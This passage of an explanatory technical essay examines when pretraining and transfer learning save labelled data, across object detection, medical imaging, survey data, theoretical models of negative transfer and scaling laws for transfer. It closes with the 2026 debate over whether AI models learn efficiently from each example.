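The number of labeled objects is probably a better guide than the number of images to when pretraining starts to matter. Ten thousand COCO images contain about 70,000 labeled objects, and 3,500 contain about 25,000. The PASCAL VOC detection set has 15,000 training images but only 2.3 objects in each, or about 35,000 objects. Pretraining still gave better results on VOC, 82.7 against 77.6, although VOC has more images than the 10,000 that were enough to train without pretraining on COCO. VOC also has only 20 categories to COCO's 80, which may have contributed.

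The kind of pretraining matters as well. ImageNet labels name the main object in a picture but don't say where it is. When Kaiming He and colleagues counted only predicted boxes that closely matched the marked ones, the networks trained from scratch scored about a point higher than the pretrained ones.

Later detectors have still used pretraining, with much more data. Siméoni and colleagues trained a detector of 100 million weights on top of their frozen DINOv3 model and matched the state of the art on COCO, which they describe as a first for a detector with frozen features. They first trained the detector on Objects365, a larger detection set, because they considered COCO's 118,000 images a small training set. *Le-DETR* (2026) notes that recent real-time detectors start from networks pretrained on four million unlabelled images and then on ImageNet, and aims to match them using ImageNet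 alone. The 2018 result therefore applies to ImageNet pretraining of that period and doesn't rule out that better pretrained features help, even when the detector is trained on all of COCO.

### Medical images

Medical scans look very little like ImageNet photographs, and the signs of disease are often tiny, such as the small red dots in a retinal photograph that can indicate diabetic eye disease. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) compared fine-tuning from ImageNet weights with training from scratch on about 250,000 retinal photographs and 223,000 chest X-rays. They measured the *AUC*, the chance that the model scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

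On the full retinal set, ResNet-50 reached 96.7% with pretraining and 96.4% without. A network with about one twentieth as many weights reached 95.8% either way. On the X-rays, pretraining helped with some diseases and hurt slightly with others. The results with fewer retinal images are more relevant to small labelled sets:

| Retinal training images | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-50, from scratch |
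|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 94.6% | 92.2% |
| 10,000 | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| 50,000 | 95.7% | 95.3% |
| 100,000 | 96.0% | 95.9% |

With 5,000 images, the pretrained network did better than one trained from scratch on 10,000 and worse than one trained from scratch on 50,000. Interpolating between those two results suggests that pretraining saved roughly 25,000 labels at that size, and the saving disappeared as the training set grew.

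Much of this gain doesn't come from reusing ImageNet features. A smaller network trained from scratch on the 5,000 images reached 93.6%, closing more than half of the gap, so ResNet-50 was partly too large for the data. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues also gave ResNet-50 random weights with the same average and spread as the pretrained weights in each layer, which keeps the scale of the weights but destroys every feature. With 10,000 images, this network reached 94.4%, a gain of 1.1 points compared with 1.5 from full pretraining. They found that the network reused features mainly in its lowest layers.

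These results are for fine-tuning. In the same study, the network did worse at 5,000 images when part of it stayed frozen. Frozen ImageNet layers still did much better than frozen random ones on the retinal images, but the advantage was smaller on the X-rays. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues didn't test fewer than 5,000 images, though many medical projects have fewer.

Later studies cover that range, and some pretrain on data closer to the new task. In *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a ResNet-50 on 36,126 retinal photographs from a diabetes data set, then used it to detect retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. With 584 labelled photographs of babies, the pretrained network reached an AUC of 95%, while the same network trained from scratch on all 5,838 reached 88%. With 58 photographs, the pretrained network reached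 84% and the one trained from scratch 72%, although the pretrained network still missed a third of the sick babies. The baseline was again a large network trained from scratch. A smaller one, or one with ImageNet weights, would probably have narrowed the gap.

A large, varied source dataset can transfer better than a smaller one that more closely matches the new task. Cao and colleagues also classified webcam and camera pictures of 31 kinds of office object, pretraining on either ImageNet or about 2,800 Amazon product pictures of the same 31 kinds. With 130 labelled target images, accuracy was 72% with ImageNet pretraining, 60% with Amazon pretraining and 35% when training from scratch.

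Fahim and Karim (2026), in *Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development*, tested pretraining on survey answers instead of images. They took 11 facts, such as age, nutrition and the number of books at home, about each of 357,709 children in 44 countries. They hid some of these facts and pretrained a small network to fill them in. They then fine-tuned the network to predict whether a child's development was on track, and compared it with *gradient boosting*, a standard method for tables that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

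| Labelled children | Pretrained network (AUC) | Gradient boosting (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65.2% | 60.8% |
| 100 | 68.3% | 63.5% |
| 200 | 70.5% | 67.5% |
| 500 | 73.4% | 71.9% |
| All | 79.9% | 81.4% |

With small training sets, pretraining helped about as much as doubling or tripling the number of labels, but with all the data it no longer helped. Without any local labels, the score ranged from 84% in Sierra Leone to 63% in Sindh, Pakistan, so a new country still needs its own test set.

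In their review, Phuntsho and colleagues report that researchers have fine-tuned self-supervised models for medical imaging with very few labels. They also note that most medical datasets contain few positive cases, which makes it important to check accuracy on sick patients separately.

### What decides whether reuse helps or harms

Reusing features can work worse than training from scratch (*negative transfer*). In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) calculated when this happens in a *deep linear network*, whose layers only multiply by matrices. The source and target labels are weighted sums of the same d inputs, each with its own weights, and the target label also has noise of variance σ². Both weight vectors have length 1, so the angle θ between them measures how much the tasks differ. The tasks are identical at 0° and have nothing in common at 90°.

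After pretraining on unlimited source data, starting from very small weights, the network has only one feature left, the source task's own weighted sum. A head on this frozen feature can only rescale it, and with n target labels its error is

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2)

The term sin²θ is the part of the target that lies outside the features, and no number of labels removes it. The rest of the error shrinks as labels are added, much like the k/n rule with a single feature. A network trained from scratch can use all d directions, so its error has no such floor. But it has to fit all d weights, and its error is σ²/(n/d − 1) when there are more labels than weights.

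The table applies their formulas to d = 500 and σ² = 0.04. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Target labels | From scratch | Frozen, 30° | Fine-tuned, 30° | Frozen, 75° | Fine-tuned, 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

At 30°, frozen features do better up to about 580 labels and worse beyond that. At 75°, reuse hurts at both of the smaller sizes, and fine-tuning on 100 labels is worse than not predicting at all. With fewer labels than inputs, many settings of the weights fit the labels exactly, and fine-tuning ends at one that keeps part of the source task. This helps if the angle is below 60° and hurts if it is above. With more labels than inputs, only one setting fits best, so fine-tuning and training from scratch give the same result. *Transfer Learning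 of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) finds the same division in ordinary regression, where poor pretrained models can cause unavoidable harm if there are more weights than labels.

Tahir and colleagues find that how much transfer helps or hurts depends on the overlap between the learned features and the target task, and on the number of target labels. In their model, transfer can fail completely even though the source and target inputs have the same distribution. They also prove that standard measures of the distance between data sets need not predict how well transfer works. A penalty on the head's weights doesn't help, because it shrinks the useful part of the single learned feature along with the rest.

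These formulas assume training from scratch with no penalty on the weights, so its error has the same peak as plain least squares. Near the peak, reuse looks good even at 90°, but adding a penalty to training from scratch removes this effect. The overall pattern also held in simulations with small nonlinear networks, where the source task lacked some of the target's hidden units. In these simulations, Tahir and colleagues could eliminate negative transfer by pretraining in a way that changed the features less, which kept the features from specializing to the source task alone.

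Reuse can also do harm in other ways, according to two theoretical papers. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) finds that pretraining on too little source data can build noise into the features, while pretraining on plenty of data reduces the number of labels the target task needs. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) proves that even a well-trained source model can do harm if it shares only a weak signal with the target task, because the weights that grew large for the source task amplify noise on the target.

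Cao and colleagues' theory ties the gain to smoothness instead. They describe transfer as adjusting the target inputs to resemble the source inputs, applying the source model unchanged, and then adjusting its output. Learning directly from m examples gives an error of order m^(−p/(2p+d)), where p is the number of times one can differentiate the ideal target function. With transfer and at least three inputs, the error is of order

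m^(−(α+1)/(2α+d))

where α measures in the same way how smooth the distributions of the inputs are. Transfer learns faster if α + 1 is greater than p, that is, if the data are smooth and the function to learn is jagged. For d = 10, p = 1 and α = 9, halving the error takes about 4,100 times as many examples when learning directly and 7 times as many with transfer.

For photographs, d is so large that these rates are useful only if α is also very large. Cao and colleagues assume that α is infinite, on the grounds that a mixture of bell curves approximates the distribution of images. They also assume that the adjusted source model can reproduce the ideal target function exactly. In the terms of *Features are fate*, this second assumption sets the floor to zero, so the theory can be used to compare how fast two methods learn but not to identify a source model whose features lack something the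 new task needs.

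## Counting the data that pretraining consumes

The savings measured so far are all savings in target labels. The source examples behind them are usually far more numerous.

### How large the source data sets are

ImageNet's contest set has 1.28 million photographs, and people checked the class of each one. Google's JFT-300M has 300 million images, over 200 times as many. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun et al., 2017) describes how an algorithm gave these images 375 million labels, using signals from web pages and user feedback. About 20% of the labels are wrong. For example, the algorithm sometimes confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses.

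DINOv3 learned from even more images, all without labels. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of vision models on ultrasound images, gives the number as 1.689 billion, selected from public Instagram posts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

| Source data | Size | Labels |
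|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million images | One per image, checked by people |
| JFT-300M | 300 million images | 375 million, assigned by an algorithm |
| DINOv3's images | 1,689 million images | None |
| Text for a 2021 transfer experiment | 24 billion characters, or about 6 billion tokens | None |
| Text for leading language models in 2026 | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | None during pretraining |

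### What self-supervised learning removes

In self-supervised learning, a 20-token sentence provides 19 training targets without any annotation, because the model learns to predict each token after the first from the tokens before it. For images, DINOv3 uses two copies of a network, a *student* and a *teacher* whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The two receive different crops of the same photograph, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. Features that stay the same across crops tend to describe the object in the picture.

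A network pretrained without labels still needs examples. One heavily altered photograph can train the first layers, but learning features that separate bird species requires pictures of many birds. In 2016, Huh, Agrawal and Efros noted in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* that no method without labels had yet produced better features than ImageNet's labels did. DINOv3's features are far better than the ones they discussed, but it is a much larger network and trained on about 1,300 times as many images as ImageNet has. Extra examples and computing power now provide much of what labels used to.

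Choosing the examples still involves some human judgment. Siméoni and colleagues trained the same model for 200,000 steps on unselected web images and again on their selected mixture. Selection raised the accuracy of a linear head on ImageNet from 84.8% to 87.2%, though part of that gain may come from the ImageNet pictures in the mixture. Accuracy on iNaturalist's plant and animal species rose from 70.1% to 87.0%, and a score for finding pictures of the same Paris landmark rose from 63.3 to 85.9. The number of source images is therefore a poor measure of how useful they are for training.

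Language models also need human work after pretraining. According to Patel, teaching a model each professional skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up grading rules.

### How features improve with more source data

Huh and colleagues pretrained AlexNet on smaller versions of ImageNet and fine-tuned it on other tasks. The table gives the results for detecting objects in PASCAL photographs. The last column shows how much of the gain over random weights each network kept. These figures are approximate because the score for random weights comes from other researchers' work.

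| Pretraining data | Detection score (0 to 100) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | – |
| 250 images per class | 54.6 | 78% |
| 500 images per class | 57.0 | 92% |
| All images | 58.3 | 100% |
| All images, with 127 broad classes instead of 1,000 | 55.5 | 84% |

Pretraining on a quarter of ImageNet gave other tasks more than three quarters of the benefit of pretraining on all of it. Accuracy on ImageNet itself depended much more on the number of images, presumably because separating its 1,000 classes requires distinctions that the other tasks don't need. Leaving out every ImageNet class that also occurs in PASCAL hardly changed the PASCAL detection score, so the benefit didn't come simply from having seen the same classes in pretraining.

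Pretraining on the 127 broad classes also produced features that separate ImageNet's narrower classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier using these features was only about 15% less accurate on the narrower classes than one using features pretrained on them directly.

All of these networks could adjust their features to the target data, which probably hid part of the damage from pretraining on less.

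Sun and colleagues pretrained a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet, on JFT-300M, or on one after the other, and then fine-tuned it. All scores run from 0 to 100, but each task has its own measure.

| Target task | ImageNet | JFT-300M | ImageNet, then JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects (COCO) | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Detecting objects (PASCAL) | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Outlining objects (PASCAL) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
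| Locating people's joints (COCO) | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

On COCO, pretraining on 250 times as many images added 2.4 points, or about one point for each tenfold increase. Sun and colleagues also pretrained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and found that scores grew with the logarithm of the number of images, most clearly when they froze the feature layers.

That curve mixes the effects of dataset size and training length, though. Each network made four passes over its subset, so those given fewer images also trained for fewer steps. The network pretrained on 30 million JFT images scored 31.9 on COCO validation images. One pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images scored 34.5, because it had made about 150 passes over them. The two networks processed roughly similar numbers of images in total, 120 million and 160 million, even though the JFT set was 25 times larger.

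The full JFT run may also understate what 300 million images can do. Its score rose from 35.0 after 1.3 passes through the data to 36.8 after four, and was still rising when the researchers stopped training after two months on 50 graphics processors. Larger networks gained more from the extra images. Sun and colleagues think this helps explain why earlier work with AlexNet and similar networks found no improvement from 100 million Flickr photographs.

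A source set this large also overlaps with the test sets. JFT-300M contained near-duplicates of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but leaving those images out of the test changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

### Measuring transfer in units of data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured the benefit of pretraining as an amount of target data. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on 24 billion characters of English text. The *effective data transferred*, D_T, is how much more Python a model of the same size would need to match the pretrained model's loss if it were trained from scratch. For example, if a pretrained model fine-tuned on 1 million characters reaches the same loss as one trained from scratch on 51 million, D_T is 50 million characters.

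With D_F for the number of fine-tuning characters and N for the number of weights, their measurements fit

D_T = 19,000 · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 142 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. One of the paper's graphs shows about 1,000 times for the same case, so the formula is accurate only to within a factor of about two.

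Given the formula's exponents, ten times as much fine-tuning data increases D_T by a factor of only 1.5, so the multiplier drops from 475 to about 72. Ten times as many weights increase D_T by a factor of 2.4. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the formula's constants changed and the 300,000 characters were equivalent to about 545 million, nearly four times as many as with pretraining on English alone.

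English web text contains some Python, which could have explained the whole benefit of pretraining on English. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. If the text had contained that much Python, mixing in another 0.3% should have doubled the effective amount. It rose by a factor of 4.5, so most of the benefit came from the English.

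The formula holds only when target data are scarce. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models did better when trained from scratch, and the pretrained versions didn't catch up even with far more data than they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*. They hadn't tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, so ossification may be avoidable.

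They also varied only the model and the target data. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, added the amount of pretraining. Barnett took 15 saved copies of a 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model from different points in its pretraining, fine-tuned each on small amounts of five kinds of data, and fitted

loss = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the loss that no amount of data removes. G, the *transfer gap*, is the part of the loss that only fine-tuning data can reduce.

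For the data set of recent mathematics papers, G was 0.17, and the pretraining term had fallen to about 0.04 after the model's full 143,000 steps. By the formula, unlimited further pretraining would remove 20% of the reducible loss (everything above E), and ten times as much fine-tuning data would remove 13%. For invented biographies set in a fictional world, G was 2.57. Unlimited further pretraining would remove only 2% of the reducible loss, and ten times as much fine-tuning data would remove 25%.

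G depends on more than how much two kinds of data differ. It was only 0.55 for a house cat's genome, which has little in common with the model's training text. Barnett attributes this low value to how little any model could learn from the genome.

*How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies the 2021 method to models that read heart traces. Fine-tuning saved data on all six target tasks, and saved the most on the tasks closest to pretraining. For a data set on structural heart disease, the exponent on the amount of fine-tuning data was 0.42, much smaller than for the close tasks. The paper interprets this as limited transfer, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had interpreted a small exponent as a sign that source and target are close. The exponent describes only how the saving grows with more target data, so a small exponent can go with a large or a small saving, depending on the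 constant that multiplies the power term.

These formulas all predict loss, but users care about task performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in pretraining loss only 39% of the time.

Theory is starting to explain why more source data reduces the need for target labels. In Du and colleagues' bound, more source data lowers the error floor but leaves the target term, k/n₂, unchanged. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) proves that the target task needs fewer examples if pretraining on more data leaves a simpler function to learn. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) gives a training method that achieves this.

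### One pretraining set, many tasks

In the Python example, pretraining on 24 billion characters of English saved 142 million characters of Python, or about 170 characters of English for each character of Python. As with the Caltech-101 probe, pretraining increased the total data used for a single task, and it reduces the total only if enough tasks share the model.

The next table is only an illustration. It assumes that every task would benefit as much as Python did and that a character of English counts the same as a character of target data. All numbers are in millions of characters per task.

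| Tasks sharing the pretraining | Share of the source data | Fine-tuning data | Total with transfer | Total from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 0.3 | 24,000 | 143 |
| 100 | 240 | 0.3 | 240 | 143 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 143 |

The data needed per task follows Baxter's a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks, a = 0.3 million and b = 24 billion. Transfer uses as much data as training each task from scratch when there are 169 tasks, and about 53 times less when there are 10,000. The from-scratch column assumes the same 40-million-weight model, and a smaller model might need less data.

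Source and target data rarely cost the same. If a specialist has to write the target data and each character costs 100 times as much as a character of web text, two tasks are enough to break even. How much source data a target label is worth also depends on how many labels are already available, as it did in Njaradi and colleagues' model.

When the source data are also labeled, the labels used for pretraining can be compared more directly with the labels it saves. With 5,000 retinal photographs, ImageNet pretraining reduced the number of labels needed by roughly 25,000. About 50 tasks would each need to save that many for the total to match ImageNet's 1.28 million labels.

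### The 2026 dispute over sample efficiency

Patel argued in June 2026 that models show little sign of learning better from each example, and that most progress has come from more and better data. By Patel's estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, so leading models train on 50,000 to a million times as much. Patel also points out that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and infers from this that data must be driving the progress, because developers can easily copy data by querying a rival's model but can't easily copy its training tricks.

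One objection is that larger models need less data, and the human brain has far more connections than a model has weights. Patel answers with the Chinchilla law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022:

loss = E + a/N^0.34 + b/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. If a lab splits a fixed computing budget between them to minimize the loss, the term for weights is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82 times, the term for data. An infinitely large model would remove the term for weights, so the term for data could grow 1.82 times without raising the loss. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, but even a tenfold reduction is far too small to close the gap. The calculation concerns the loss in predicting text, and Lourie and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about applying it to skills.

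Another objection is that evolution did the pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is much too small to hold a large model's weights, and that evolution more likely determined how the brain learns than what it knows. Patel also doesn't think a lifetime of sights and sounds explains the difference, because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent as others despite receiving far less sensory data.

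The essayist Samuel Knoche disagrees, arguing that teenagers don't really learn to drive in 30 hours because they bring nearly two decades of earlier experience to the lessons. Comparing them with a network that starts from random weights is like comparing a linear probe with training from scratch and crediting the whole difference to the learning method. Knoche accepts that current methods lack some ideas, especially for learning a reusable model of the world, but also blames the size of the computer in a car, which limits the driving model to a small fraction of the brain's capacity.

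A commenter on Knoche's essay agreed that the comparison is unfair but objected that nobody has a general algorithm that could spend 18 years exploring, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. Earlier experience may be necessary for quick learning but not enough to explain it.

Some evidence suggests that people and networks learn alike in other respects. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, taught the same rule-learning task to 530 people and to transformers. Both responded very similarly to changes in how varied or repetitive the training examples were. However, learners that respond alike to the mix of examples can still need very different numbers of them.

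The disagreement about learning after pretraining is more telling, because by then the model has earlier experience too. Patel's strongest point is that an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language, while a pretrained model still needs enormous amounts of expert data for each new skill. But 1,000 worked examples greatly improved Muennighoff and colleagues' model at competition mathematics, and frozen image features need only a few pictures per class. In those cases the model probably had most of the ability already. The amount of data that labs buy is also a loose guide to the minimum needed, since they are paying for reliable commercial performance and have little reason to use fewer examples.

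Patel doesn't think this inefficiency will keep the models from being useful. A lab can use enormous amounts of data to teach a model one skill, and the model can then use that skill in billions of sessions, much as the 10,000 tasks in the table share their 24 billion characters.
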